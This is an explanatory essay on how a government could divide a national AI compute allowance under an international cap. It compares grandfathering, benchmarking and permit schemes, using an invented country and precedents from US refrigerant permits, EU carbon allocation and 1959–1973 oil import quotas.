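# Dividing a national AI compute allowance among firms, government and researchers

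## What a national compute allowance is and who wants a share

A national compute allowance is the total computing power that a country may hold or use for artificial intelligence under an international cap. No such cap is in force. Several groups have proposed treaties that would restrict AI hardware or its use, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. A government that accepted an allowance would have to decide how much to give each AI company, its own agencies and universities. No government has done this yet, so most of the evidence comes from other things that governments have rationed, such as oil imports and radio spectrum, and from public programmes that allocate computing time without a national cap.

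"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers count the work in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. During training, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, mostly to serve customers. Developers pay for training before the model earns anything, and their inference costs rise with every new user.

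### Counting chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to control. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can find it. An authority can keep chips from a user because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that are easy to copy. Officials can also measure computing power, and very few firms make the hardware.

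The chip supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. They expect inspectors to be able to track new chips from the factory. They are less hopeful about chips that have already left the factory, because satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

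Because chips differ in speed, a cap needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates this in *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates, by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

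Peak speed is a rough guide to how useful a chip is. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A company with a fixed number of permits could therefore keep expanding its service for some time by replacing old chips with ones better suited to inference.

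### A ceiling on one training run, or a cap on the total

Treaty proposals limit compute in two quite different ways, and only one of them creates something to divide.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, smaller ones would need neither, and existing models could stay in service. The limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use, took about four times as much compute by the paper's figures. Even the largest lawful run would need very little hardware, as a thousand H100s working at half their peak speed could finish it in about twelve days. A government enforcing this rule would need licences and inspectors, but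 it would have almost nothing to divide among developers, because one developer's run would not reduce what others could use.

Other parts of the same plan come closer to rationing. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. The plan would also cap chip production, as would one other of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A cap would make chips scarce, but buyers would still compete for them in the market unless a government intervened.

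Under a national total, compute held by one user is unavailable to everyone else in the country. The most detailed description of such a total is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Countries also limit the growth of their compute and robots. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, which governments distribute by auctioning permits, according to the blogger Buteau.

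Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The American allowance in Plan A, 5 billion, is about 250 times that. But the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 5 billion early in 2031, and a cap at that level in 2032 could be a tight limit. It is doubtful that the stock can grow so fast for so long. Epoch AI thinks the spending behind it cannot keep accelerating unless AI transforms the economy.

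Plan A describes a limit on growth, which makes dividing the allowance politically easier. While the total is still rising, a government can let every holder keep what it has, so only the additions are in dispute. A cap set below existing holdings is much harsher, because some holders have to switch machines off.

Governments have not agreed to either sort of treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. In September 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took up the idea of "pausing or pacing" frontier AI, and AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) made Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown. A country that limited its total compute without a treaty would face the same problem of dividing it at home.

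### What one permit would cover

A permit is the right to hold or use one unit of compute within the national allowance. This definition leaves many details undecided, and how they are decided changes who gains.

A permit could cover either a chip or the operations performed over a year. Koopmanschap and Barten note a similar choice for compute thresholds, which can refer to operations per second or to total operations. An allowance of ten million H100-equivalents is a stock. The operations those chips perform in a year, about 3 × 10²⁹ at half speed, are a flow. Inspectors can check a stock by counting machines in a building, while a flow needs a meter on every cluster. But a flow suits users whose needs come in bursts. A university that wants a lot of compute for six weeks could buy permits for just that work, whereas under a stock rule it would have to hold permits all year or rent from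 someone who does.

Even a simple count of chips depends on when each chip is counted. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, or about 12 million if it takes two. A rule that counted chips on delivery would therefore include far more than one that counted them once they were switched on.

A compute cap could cover inference, which means running trained models for customers, as well as training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A cap on training alone would leave about half of that compute outside the system and give every lab a reason to label research as customer service. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart inside a running data centre.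 Scher and colleagues think this is feasible, at first with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips and later with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. A cap on both uses avoids the labelling problem but makes ordinary customers compete with research for the same permits.

The allowance also needs a rule for which chips count towards it. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). American companies own a similar share of the world's AI compute, but the match is partly a coincidence, since these companies commonly build data centres abroad. A government would have a different total to divide depending on whether the treaty counted chips by location or by the owner's nationality.

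### Owners and users

The one of these choices that matters most to companies is whether a permit binds the chip's owner or its user, which in AI are often different firms.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The ranking by use is very different. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five American frontier labs, the companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable models.

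| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, with some rented |
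| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The estimates have wide ranges, so OpenAI may well not have a lead over Google DeepMind. It is much more certain that OpenAI rents almost all of its compute. By these estimates, OpenAI would start with more permits than any other lab if they were allocated by use, but with almost none if they were allocated by ownership, and it would then depend on what its suppliers chose to rent to it.

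An allowance that binds the owners of chips is easier to enforce than one that binds the users, because there are few large owners and they know where their machines are. It would also give cloud companies considerable power over AI labs, some of which are their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and trains competing models. Binding the users puts the permit with the company that decides what to train, as a government worried about dangerous models would want. But users change faster than owners. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had built for itself.

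It is not always obvious who the user is, either. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on machines that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that counting this capacity as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors own some data centres jointly with the technology company whose name is on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns such compute informally, without strict legal tests, which is workable for research but would not be for a permit law.

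The five labs' median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. The users of the remaining compute would want permits too. Meta and Google run large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers serve open models, and other companies use AI chips for video, biology and robotics. Academic scientists are in the weakest position. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned in May that rising chip costs could price researchers out, and asked Congress for more money for the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives them access to compute.

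All these figures, shares as well as totals, go out of date quickly. By July 2026, about 60 of the largest data centres, finished or under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, which *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports as 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of roughly 44 million, but the estimate is loose because some of the sites are unfinished. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025 and were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year, while the world total triples, reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The date on which a government measures holdings could therefore matter to these firms as much as the formula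 it then applies.

### Scarcity rent and the tests for a rule

A cap gives each permit a value of its own. Suppose owning and running one H100-equivalent costs $10,000 a year, and the least valuable use still running under the cap is worth $13,000 a year. Someone shut out by the cap would pay up to about $3,000 for permission to run one more chip. That $3,000 is the scarcity rent, which exists only because the cap limits the total. The permit's holder did nothing to produce it. In the Plan A scenario, robots also need permits, and the corresponding price is around $200,000 per robot in 2032, though that figure is a guess.

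Compute is already scarce without any treaty. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on the industry, and Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Ordinary scarcity like this usually eases slowly as high prices fund new factories. Under a cap, however, high permit prices don't increase the supply of permits, so the rent from holding them lasts as long as the cap does. Throughout that time, there is a temptation to spend money on lawyers, lobbyists and unneeded chips to win the rent. Economists call such spending rent-seeking.

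Every way of dividing an allowance gives the rent to somebody, and a government can judge the result on six points. The obvious one is best use, meaning whether permits reach the people who can do most with them. This is normally measured by willingness to pay, but that measure is flawed here because a system that picks advertisements may earn a fortune while an experiment on controlling AI earns nothing. Fairness is harder to define because the claimants appeal to different principles. A lab may cite the billions it has invested, a newcomer equal treatment, and a university the public benefit of its work.

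Competition depends on whether a firm with no permits can get some, and whether a firm with many can keep rivals from getting enough. Safety depends on who trains the most powerful models and on how firms behave before the cap takes effect, since a rule that rewards large holdings encourages firms to rush to build them up. Running a rule also requires inspectors and an appeals process, causes delay, and exposes trade secrets to the people who check. The rule has to withstand abuse by companies that hoard or misreport and by officials who favour their friends. Sastry and colleagues name leaks of commercial information and the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute.

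No rule is likely to do well on all six. A sale, for example, might send permits to high-value uses but leave universities with nothing, while a panel of officials could protect universities but be open to lobbying.

### An invented country

A hypothetical country with invented figures makes the rules easier to compare. Its users held 14 million H100-equivalents before the cap, and its international allowance is 10 million.

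| Holder | Holdings before the cap (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 6.0 | 43% |
| Lab B | 4.0 | 29% |
| Lab C | 2.0 | 14% |
| Newcomers | 1.0 | 7% |
| Government | 0.6 | 4% |
| Universities | 0.4 | 3% |
| **Total** | **14.0** | **100%** |

The country is simpler than the United States in two respects. Its labs own the chips they use, so there is no dispute between owners and users, and it has no advertising or cloud businesses competing for permits. As a result, its three labs hold 86% of all compute, a far larger share than frontier labs hold in reality. Its cap is also the harsh kind, set below existing holdings. At the $3,000 rent assumed above, its 10 million permits would be worth $30 billion a year to whoever received them.

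The current holders must give up 4 million H100-equivalents between them. If the newcomers, the government and the universities keep their combined 2 million, the three labs must cut from 12 million to 8 million, losing a third of their machines. If the labs take the entire allowance, they still lose 2 million, and everyone else has to shut down.

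## Free shares based on past use

A government can avoid many arguments by giving existing users most of the allowance for free. This is called grandfathering when the free permits are proportional to past use. Governments have done this with refrigerant gases and carbon emissions, in both cases to divide a limited national total after accepting international limits.

### Two formulas

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe the two common ways of calculating free permits. The formula for grandfathering is

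permits = scaling factor × past use

and the scaling factor is the same for everybody. In the invented country the allowance is 10 million H100-equivalents and past use is 14 million, so the factor is 10/14. Every holder keeps about 71% of its machines.

Benchmarking takes account of how efficiently a firm works:

permits = output × efficiency standard × adjustment

Output is whatever the firm makes, such as tonnes of steel. The efficiency standard is the number of permits a well-run firm needs per unit of output. In the European Union's carbon market, it reflects the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of plants in a sector, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The adjustment is normally one, but a regulator can raise it for firms that might move abroad or lower it as a penalty. Firms that beat the standard have permits left to sell, and wasteful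 firms have to buy more.

Suppose officials in the invented country can measure output, and Lab B gets 25% more output from each chip than anyone else. If a million H100-equivalents elsewhere produce one unit, Lab B's 4 million produce five units, and the country produces 15. With Lab B as the standard, each unit earns 0.8 million permits. The total is 12 million permits, which exceeds the allowance of 10 million even though only one firm meets the standard, so the government has to multiply every share by a further 10/12.

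| Holder | Before the cap | Grandfathering | Benchmarking, scaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 6.0 | 4.29 | 4.00 |
| Lab B | 4.0 | 2.86 | 3.33 |
| Lab C | 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Newcomers | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Government | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Universities | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The change of formula gives Lab B permits for about 0.48 million more H100-equivalents, worth $1.4 billion a year at the $3,000 rent assumed earlier, while everyone else loses a little.

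Benchmarking is hard to apply to AI because AI has no standard unit of output comparable to a tonne of steel. Officials could count tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, but a token of spam would count as much as a token of legal advice, and a lab can produce more of either at will. Training runs and university experiments have no regular output, so benchmarking suits inference much better than research.

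### A permit scheme for AI

Bornstein and Bedi propose a benchmarking scheme for AI, mainly to save energy and help academics and smaller companies. Companies above a certain size would receive free annual permits for the electric power they use on inference, and could sell the permits or save them for later years. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on it would damage research.

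In their version, a company's output is the number of FLOP it performs, and the efficiency standard is an amount of power per FLOP. A company that exactly meets the standard can do as much computing as before. One that needs 20% less power per FLOP than the standard can do 25% more computing, or sell the allowance it doesn't use.

They want the permits to be free because companies might otherwise move to countries without a scheme. This argument is weaker under an international cap, since a lab that moved would need room in another country's allowance, though it still applies to countries outside the treaty. They also reject equal shares, arguing that a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, would have to turn customers away if it received no more than a small start-up.

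As it stands, the scheme could not enforce a national allowance because the formula does not cap output. If every company doubled its computing at the same efficiency, the number of permits would double too. A government with a fixed total would have to divide that total by the sum of all the calculated shares and multiply each share by the result, as in the invented country. Bornstein and Bedi expect the standard to tighten as companies become more efficient, and computing to fall as a result. But under their formula, a company that improves as fast as the standard can perform as many FLOP as before while using less electricity.

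They also offer a proof that trading reduces computing. In their model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of each operation, *a*. Without permits, it performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly performance improves with compute. If permits trade at a price *b* per operation, the number falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* equal to 1 and a permit price equal to 30% of the computing cost, the company performs about 12% fewer operations.

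Under that result, the number of free permits a company receives does not affect how much it computes, because using a permit always means giving up the money from selling it. This is the standard economic argument that free shares do little harm to the best use of compute. Trading corrects the initial division, which affects only how wealth is distributed.

But the proof assumes that each company's free share is fixed, which the proposal doesn't require. If future shares depend on recent computing, as they would under the rolling average that Bornstein and Bedi mention, a company that runs an extra operation uses up a permit now but receives more permits later. For a company that just meets the standard, the later permits roughly offset the one it used, removing most of the reason to cut back. With a scaling factor of 10/12, the company would still recover about five-sixths of the permit's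 cost. Grandfathering avoids this problem if the government picks the baseline years once and never updates them.

### Refrigerant gases in the United States

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners and also warm the climate. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut them. The US Congress passed a law to do so in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The law requires an 85% cut by 2036 and leaves the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to divide what remains. HFCs differ in how strongly they warm the climate, as chips differ in computing power, so the permits count each gas by its warming effect.

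Under EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), the agency calculates a company's share of the general pool by averaging its three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and dividing the result by the total of all companies' averages. Congress had ordered the agency to serve a few priority uses first, including military ones. Military uses took two-thirds of the priority permits for 2025, based on the figures in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2024).

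The national limit was 90% of the historical level in 2022 and 2023. It is 60% from 2024 to 2028 and will drop to 30% in 2029. The 2024 cut was a little deeper than the one in the invented country. National Refrigerants, a large importer, went from 19.8 million permits to 12.8 million, according to EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). The method stayed the same after the cut, and EPA's *HFC Allowances* shows that the permits issued on 1 October 2026 for use in 2027 are still based on business done between 2011 and 2019.

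Companies with no history drew on a small reserve, which held 7.5 million permits in 2022, less than 3% of the total. They shared it with importers and priority users whom the agency had overlooked. The agency kept the earlier newcomers in the system after 2023 but opened no new reserve. The same share of the invented country's allowance would be about 0.27 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier labs by compute, was using more than twice that much at the end of 2025.

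Firms that don't receive free permits have to buy them from firms that do. The share of general HFC permits transferred between companies rose from about 6.5% in 2023 to 12% in 2025, but most permits stay with the firms that received them from EPA. Buying can work well for a determined firm: First Continental International imported about seven times its own free share in 2025. EPA reports that some sellers have left the HFC business and transfer their permits only for the money, so some expanding firms are in effect paying former competitors for the right to trade.

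Two companies challenged the method in court. RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice, argued that Congress had given the agency unlimited power to choose who may take part in the market. The industry association AHRI (2023) had noted that the law does not say how to divide the permits. IGas, an importer that supplies the repair trade, objected to the exclusion of 2020 because its part of the market had grown since the baseline years.

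Both lost in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges found that Congress had modelled the law on earlier programmes for ozone-depleting gases, which divided permits by past market share, and that this was enough guidance. The Supreme Court declined to hear Choice's appeal on 22 June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

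The ruling may protect a compute law less than it seems to. Compute has no earlier programmes from which judges could infer what Congress meant. The D.C. Circuit also treated the division of HFC permits as a narrow technical matter and repeated the rule that an agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy. An American law on compute would be safer if Congress wrote the formula into it.

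### Choosing the baseline date

Free shares based on past use can lead companies to increase their use before a cap begins, and this seems to have happened with HFCs. American imports of HFCs in 2021, the year after the law passed, were about 2.15 times those of 2020. Five companies accounted for 97% of the net increase, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023). The agency concluded that some importers had increased imports in the hope that shares would be based on company records, and it excluded both years when calculating shares. Importers replied that they were serving a growing repair market. The appeals court accepted the exclusion of 2020 because of the pandemic and the disruption a change would cause, and did not rule on stockpiling.

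Free permits alone would be a weak reason for AI companies to do the same with chips. Suppose Lab B in the invented country buys 2 million extra H100-equivalents before the baseline date. Total past use rises to 16 million and the scaling factor falls to 10/16, so Lab B receives 3.75 million permits instead of 2.86 million. Lab A's share drops to 3.75 million and the universities' to 0.25 million. Lab B's extra permits are worth about $2.7 billion a year. At Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 per H100, the extra chips would cost $60 billion, and the permits alone would take more than twenty years to cover that.

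Hoarding chips just to win permits therefore looks like a bad investment, unless the rent is much higher than $3,000. HFCs are different, because importers can store the gas and sell it later. AI labs are more likely to bring forward purchases they had already planned, which costs much less and produces the rush to build that a safety treaty is supposed to prevent. A baseline that counted FLOP performed instead of chips owned would be even cheaper to inflate, because a lab could run idle machines on pointless work for little more than the price of the electricity.

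An early baseline date prevents this, but it also allocates permits according to an outdated market. In 2028, HFC companies' shares will reflect their business nine to seventeen years earlier. That is tolerable in a fairly stable industry, but the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone, so a baseline only one year old would have missed two-thirds of the stock. It could also credit the wrong company. A count of users at the end of 2025 would probably have credited SpaceXAI with the use of its Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic later agreed to rent.

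Averaging several years does not solve the problem. EPA pointed out that inflated years still raise the average if they are among a company's three highest. In an industry growing as fast as AI, the latest years would nearly always be the highest.

### National plans for carbon permits in Europe

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Until 2012, each member state wrote a national allocation plan that set the total number of permits for its industry and each plant's share. Schleich, Betz and Rogge (2007), in *EU Emission Trading*, evaluated 25 of these plans and observed that they "predetermine winners and losers".

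Governments set generous limits. The Czech plan for the first round allowed 97.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the plants emitted 82.5 million in 2005, according to CAN Europe (2006), a network of campaign groups. Part of that 18% surplus came from an unexpected fall in emissions, but the plan also exceeded the previous level of about 91 million tonnes, which had held for several years. The Czech ministries then proposed almost 102 million tonnes for the second round.

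The surplus was a problem beyond the Czech Republic too. Christoph writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that over-allocation made permit prices crash across the market, and that the market began to work properly once regulators tightened the cap.

A compute treaty with a fixed national total would prevent this failure, since a government that favoured one lab would have to take permits from another. But if countries' allowances depended on their past use, each government would have a reason to overstate in the international negotiations how much compute its companies had been running.

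Free permits also produced windfall profits, which are gains a company does nothing to earn. A coal power station that uses a permit can no longer sell it, so the owner adds the permit's market price to the price of electricity, as if the owner had paid for it, and keeps the extra revenue.

This can happen even when a company has too few permits. According to European Commission guidance on the second round, governments had generally been stricter with power generators than with other sectors. But a generator with free permits for 90% of its emissions buys only the last 10%, and in a competitive market it may recover the price of all its permits, including the free ones, from its customers. AI labs could do the same when they sell access to their models. Free permits wouldn't make AI cheaper for customers than an auction would, as long as the free shares did not depend on current output.

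Many governments were slow to change the formula. Neuhoff, Ahman and colleagues found in *Implications of Announced Phase II National Allocation Plans for the EU ETS* that most second-round plans still relied on past emissions, often those of 2005, when the market was already running. A company that saw this had good reason to expect that if it cut emissions now, it would get fewer permits later.

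New plants also received free permits. Neuhoff and colleagues showed in the 2007 journal version of their paper that these permits shifted investment towards fossil fuels, and in many countries towards the dirtiest ones, because dirtier plants received more permits. A government that gave every new data centre free compute permits based on its planned size would similarly reward companies for planning large ones.

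From 2013 the EU replaced the national approach with common rules. Power plants now usually have to buy their permits, although ten newer member states could keep some free ones for a time to modernise their electricity supply, as EUbusiness explains. Manufacturers still receive free permits based on benchmarks, sometimes with conditions. For example, EPA Ireland's *Stationary installations* lists a climate plan and investments as conditions for extra permits in district heating. The usual justification for free permits is that manufacturers might otherwise move production abroad. AI labs, which sell worldwide, would surely ask for the same treatment.

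### The case for free shares

Even so, grandfathering has a good political record. EPA reports that most permit holders, industry associations and environmental groups supported the 2011–2019 baseline, and two associations went to court to defend it. The objections came mainly from importers and their customers in the repair trade. Such support can help a government keep a cap in place through its first years, but it comes from those who already have shares, and companies that do not exist yet cannot comment.

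Allocating shares by past use is also quick if the records exist. Congress gave the agency 270 days to write its first rule, and the agency could use company reports from an older greenhouse gas programme. Compute has no similar reporting programme. Using the invented country's scaling factor and rent, the difference between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute is worth about $2 billion a year. A government would need to require companies to report their use before the baseline date, and the companies may well guess what the reports are for.

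The best argument for free shares is that companies have already spent money on their machines. Suppose that $7,000 of the $10,000 annual cost of an H100-equivalent is its purchase price, spread over its life, and that compute sold for exactly its full cost before the cap. Lab A has to switch off 1.71 million machines and cannot recover what it paid for them, so it loses about $12 billion a year. With free permits, it gains the $3,000 rent on each of the 4.29 million machines it keeps running, or about $12.9 billion a year, which would roughly offset the loss, whereas an auction would leave it with the whole loss.

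The rent from the free shares balances Lab A's loss only until the idle machines reach the age at which it would have scrapped them anyway. If the shares have no end date, the rent continues after that, and the compensation becomes a permanent income that firms have reason to lobby for, as American oil refiners did under import quotas.

A government could avoid this by announcing at the start that free shares will shrink over the working life of the existing chips. Europe's power plants had free permits for eight years before most of them had to buy permits. American HFC companies know that their present formula expires after 2028. The national limit will halve in 2029, but as of July 2026 the EPA had not adopted a new formula.

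## Oil import quotas in the United States, 1959 to 1973

For fourteen years, the US government's Mandatory Oil Import Program gave refiners free rights to import foreign crude oil. These rights were often worth a dollar or more a barrel, and the program ran long enough to show how companies and officials behave once free permits become valuable.

Large discoveries in Venezuela and the Middle East had made foreign oil cheaper than American oil by the 1950s. The government first asked companies to limit imports voluntarily. Cicchetti and Gillen (1973) explain why this failed in *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program*, drawing largely on law professor Kenneth Dam's *Implementation of Import Quotas* (1971). Many companies ignored the government's request. New firms wanted import shares and established importers wanted larger ones, and granting them all would have more than doubled imports. The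 limits also covered only crude oil, so importers switched to partly refined oil, imports of which rose by 6,700% between 1957 and 1958.

President Eisenhower made the limits compulsory in March 1959, under a law that let him restrict imports that threatened national security. The argument was that cheap foreign oil would discourage companies from finding and pumping oil at home, leaving the country short if foreign supplies stopped. The limits suited domestic producers well. A statement of the policy in the U.S. Department of Energy's *1969 US Petroleum Imports* (1969) called for imports low enough to encourage every part of the domestic industry to expand.

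East of the Rocky Mountains, the ceiling on imports was 9% of demand at first and 12.2% of domestic production from 1962. The West Coast produced less oil than it used and could import enough to fill the gap.

### Tickets for refiners

A binding limit on imports creates two prices for the same oil, so the right to buy at the lower price is worth money. The United States Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973) lists foreign governments, foreign exporters, the US government and American importers as possible recipients of that right. The programme gave most of the import rights, which people in the industry called tickets, to American refiners, who were easy to identify and used nearly all the crude.

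Early shares depended heavily on past imports. Established importers initially kept at least 80% of what they had imported under the voluntary programme, and the government reduced this guarantee in stages until it ended in December 1970. The government also allocated shares on a sliding scale based on how much oil a refiner processed. In 1969, a refiner east of the Rockies received import tickets for 19.5% of the first 10,000 barrels a day it processed, 11% of the next 20,000, 7% of the next 70,000 and 3% of everything above that.

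| Oil processed (barrels a day) | Tickets (barrels a day) | Tickets as a share of oil processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,950 | 19.5% |
| 30,000 | 4,150 | 13.8% |
| 100,000 | 9,050 | 9.1% |
| 500,000 | 21,050 | 4.2% |

If a ticket was worth a dollar a barrel, the smallest refiner in the table received a subsidy of almost 20 cents on each barrel it processed, and the largest received about 4 cents. The stated reason for the difference was to keep small refiners competitive. The court in *Skelly Oil Co. v. Udall* (1968, CounselStack) found that one of the programme's basic aims was to help independent inland refiners against integrated companies.

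Many inland refiners had little use for foreign oil because moving it from the coast cost too much. The rules prohibited them from selling their tickets but let them exchange oil. An inland refiner would assign its ticket to a coastal refiner, which imported the cheap foreign oil and in return supplied the inland refiner with domestic oil below the market price. This had much the same effect as selling the ticket. If tickets were worth $1.20 a barrel, an inland refiner with tickets for 1,000 barrels could save up to $1,200 on its domestic oil. The rules may have banned open sales because politicians didn't want to admit publicly that the free tickets had a cash value, an explanation the Tariff Commission takes from Dam.

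A ticket's value depended on the gap between domestic and foreign oil prices on the East Coast. In July 1972, sour crude from West Texas sold on the East Coast for $3.93 a barrel, while similar oil from Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela averaged about $2.75, including shipping and import duty. A ticket for such oil was therefore worth about $1.20. For sweeter crude, like Louisiana's, it was worth about $1.00.

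A ticket lost value when the price of foreign oil rose, and shipping costs varied widely. At spot rates, carrying a barrel from Saudi Arabia to Philadelphia cost $3.61 in October 1970 and 68 cents in April 1972. During the tanker shortage, foreign oil shipped on spot charters cost at least as much on the East Coast as oil from the Gulf Coast, according to *Letter From the Director of the Office of Emergency Preparedness (Lincoln)*. Companies left part of their import quota unused.

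### The exceptions

The programme had an appeals board from the start, with one official each from the Interior, Defense and Commerce departments. It could correct errors and help companies in hardship, but only within the import ceiling. A 1963 proclamation omitted the reference to the ceiling, which commentators took as an extension of the board's powers. In March 1973 President Nixon removed the limit on how much oil the board could allocate. Dam complained that the board's opinions were so general that neither they nor the regulations set out its principles for allocating oil.

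Larger favours came through private negotiation. In the mid-1960s the Interior Department let Phillips Petroleum import 50,000 barrels of crude a day into Puerto Rico and ship gasoline to the mainland, in return for a promise to invest around $220 million on the island. Sun Oil, Texaco and others then obtained special allocations. A refiner without one could not compete on the island, so the department effectively controlled who entered the industry.

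In the Virgin Islands, Interior Secretary Udall chose Hess Oil, whose founder had lobbied openly, over Coastal States Gas. He then ruled out more refineries there, to protect the reefs and beaches. The Tariff Commission found no published explanation of why Hess had won. The government recovered some of the rent from these deals, since the companies had to create jobs and pay 50 cents a barrel into a conservation fund.

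Petrochemical firms won tickets in 1965 after a long campaign. They argued, correctly, that the quotas made their raw materials more expensive than those of foreign competitors. Most of them did not use crude oil directly, so they exchanged their tickets for materials they could use. The government defined a petrochemical plant as one that turned more than half of its inputs, by weight, into petrochemicals. Plants above this threshold received tickets based on everything they processed, and plants just below it received none under this provision.

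Weeks after the programme began, Eisenhower exempted oil that arrived overland, because pipelines from neighbouring countries seemed safer than sea routes. Mexico had no pipeline to the American market, so companies shipped Mexican oil by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, trucked it across the border into Mexico and straight back, and loaded it onto another tanker for the East Coast. The government accepted this as an overland import until it gave Mexico its own quota, around the end of 1970.

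Canada's exemption mattered far more, because Canadian oil made up 39% of American oil imports in 1969. In 1970 the US government capped imports from Canada, even though it regarded Canada as an unusually secure supplier.

Bohi and Russell, in *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy*, call energy security a "Christmas tree" on which all sorts of groups could hang special advantages. The goal was vague enough to justify almost any claim. They also point out that the biggest companies did badly. The major importers had to share the quota with inland refiners, small refiners and chemical firms, and lost nearly every dispute over the rules. The sliding scale and the exceptions therefore don't fit a simple account of the largest firms capturing the regulator. Politicians spread the rent widely, at consumers' expense, among groups that might otherwise have fought the programme.

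### The Cabinet Task Force

By the late 1960s oil producers disliked the growing number of special allocations, and consumer groups had noticed the cost. In 1969 Nixon's administration set up a Cabinet Task Force led by Labor Secretary George Shultz. Its majority, which included the Secretaries of State and Defense, recommended replacing the quotas with a tariff, or import tax. Under a tariff, anyone who pays can import without a ticket, and the government collects money that would otherwise go to ticket holders.

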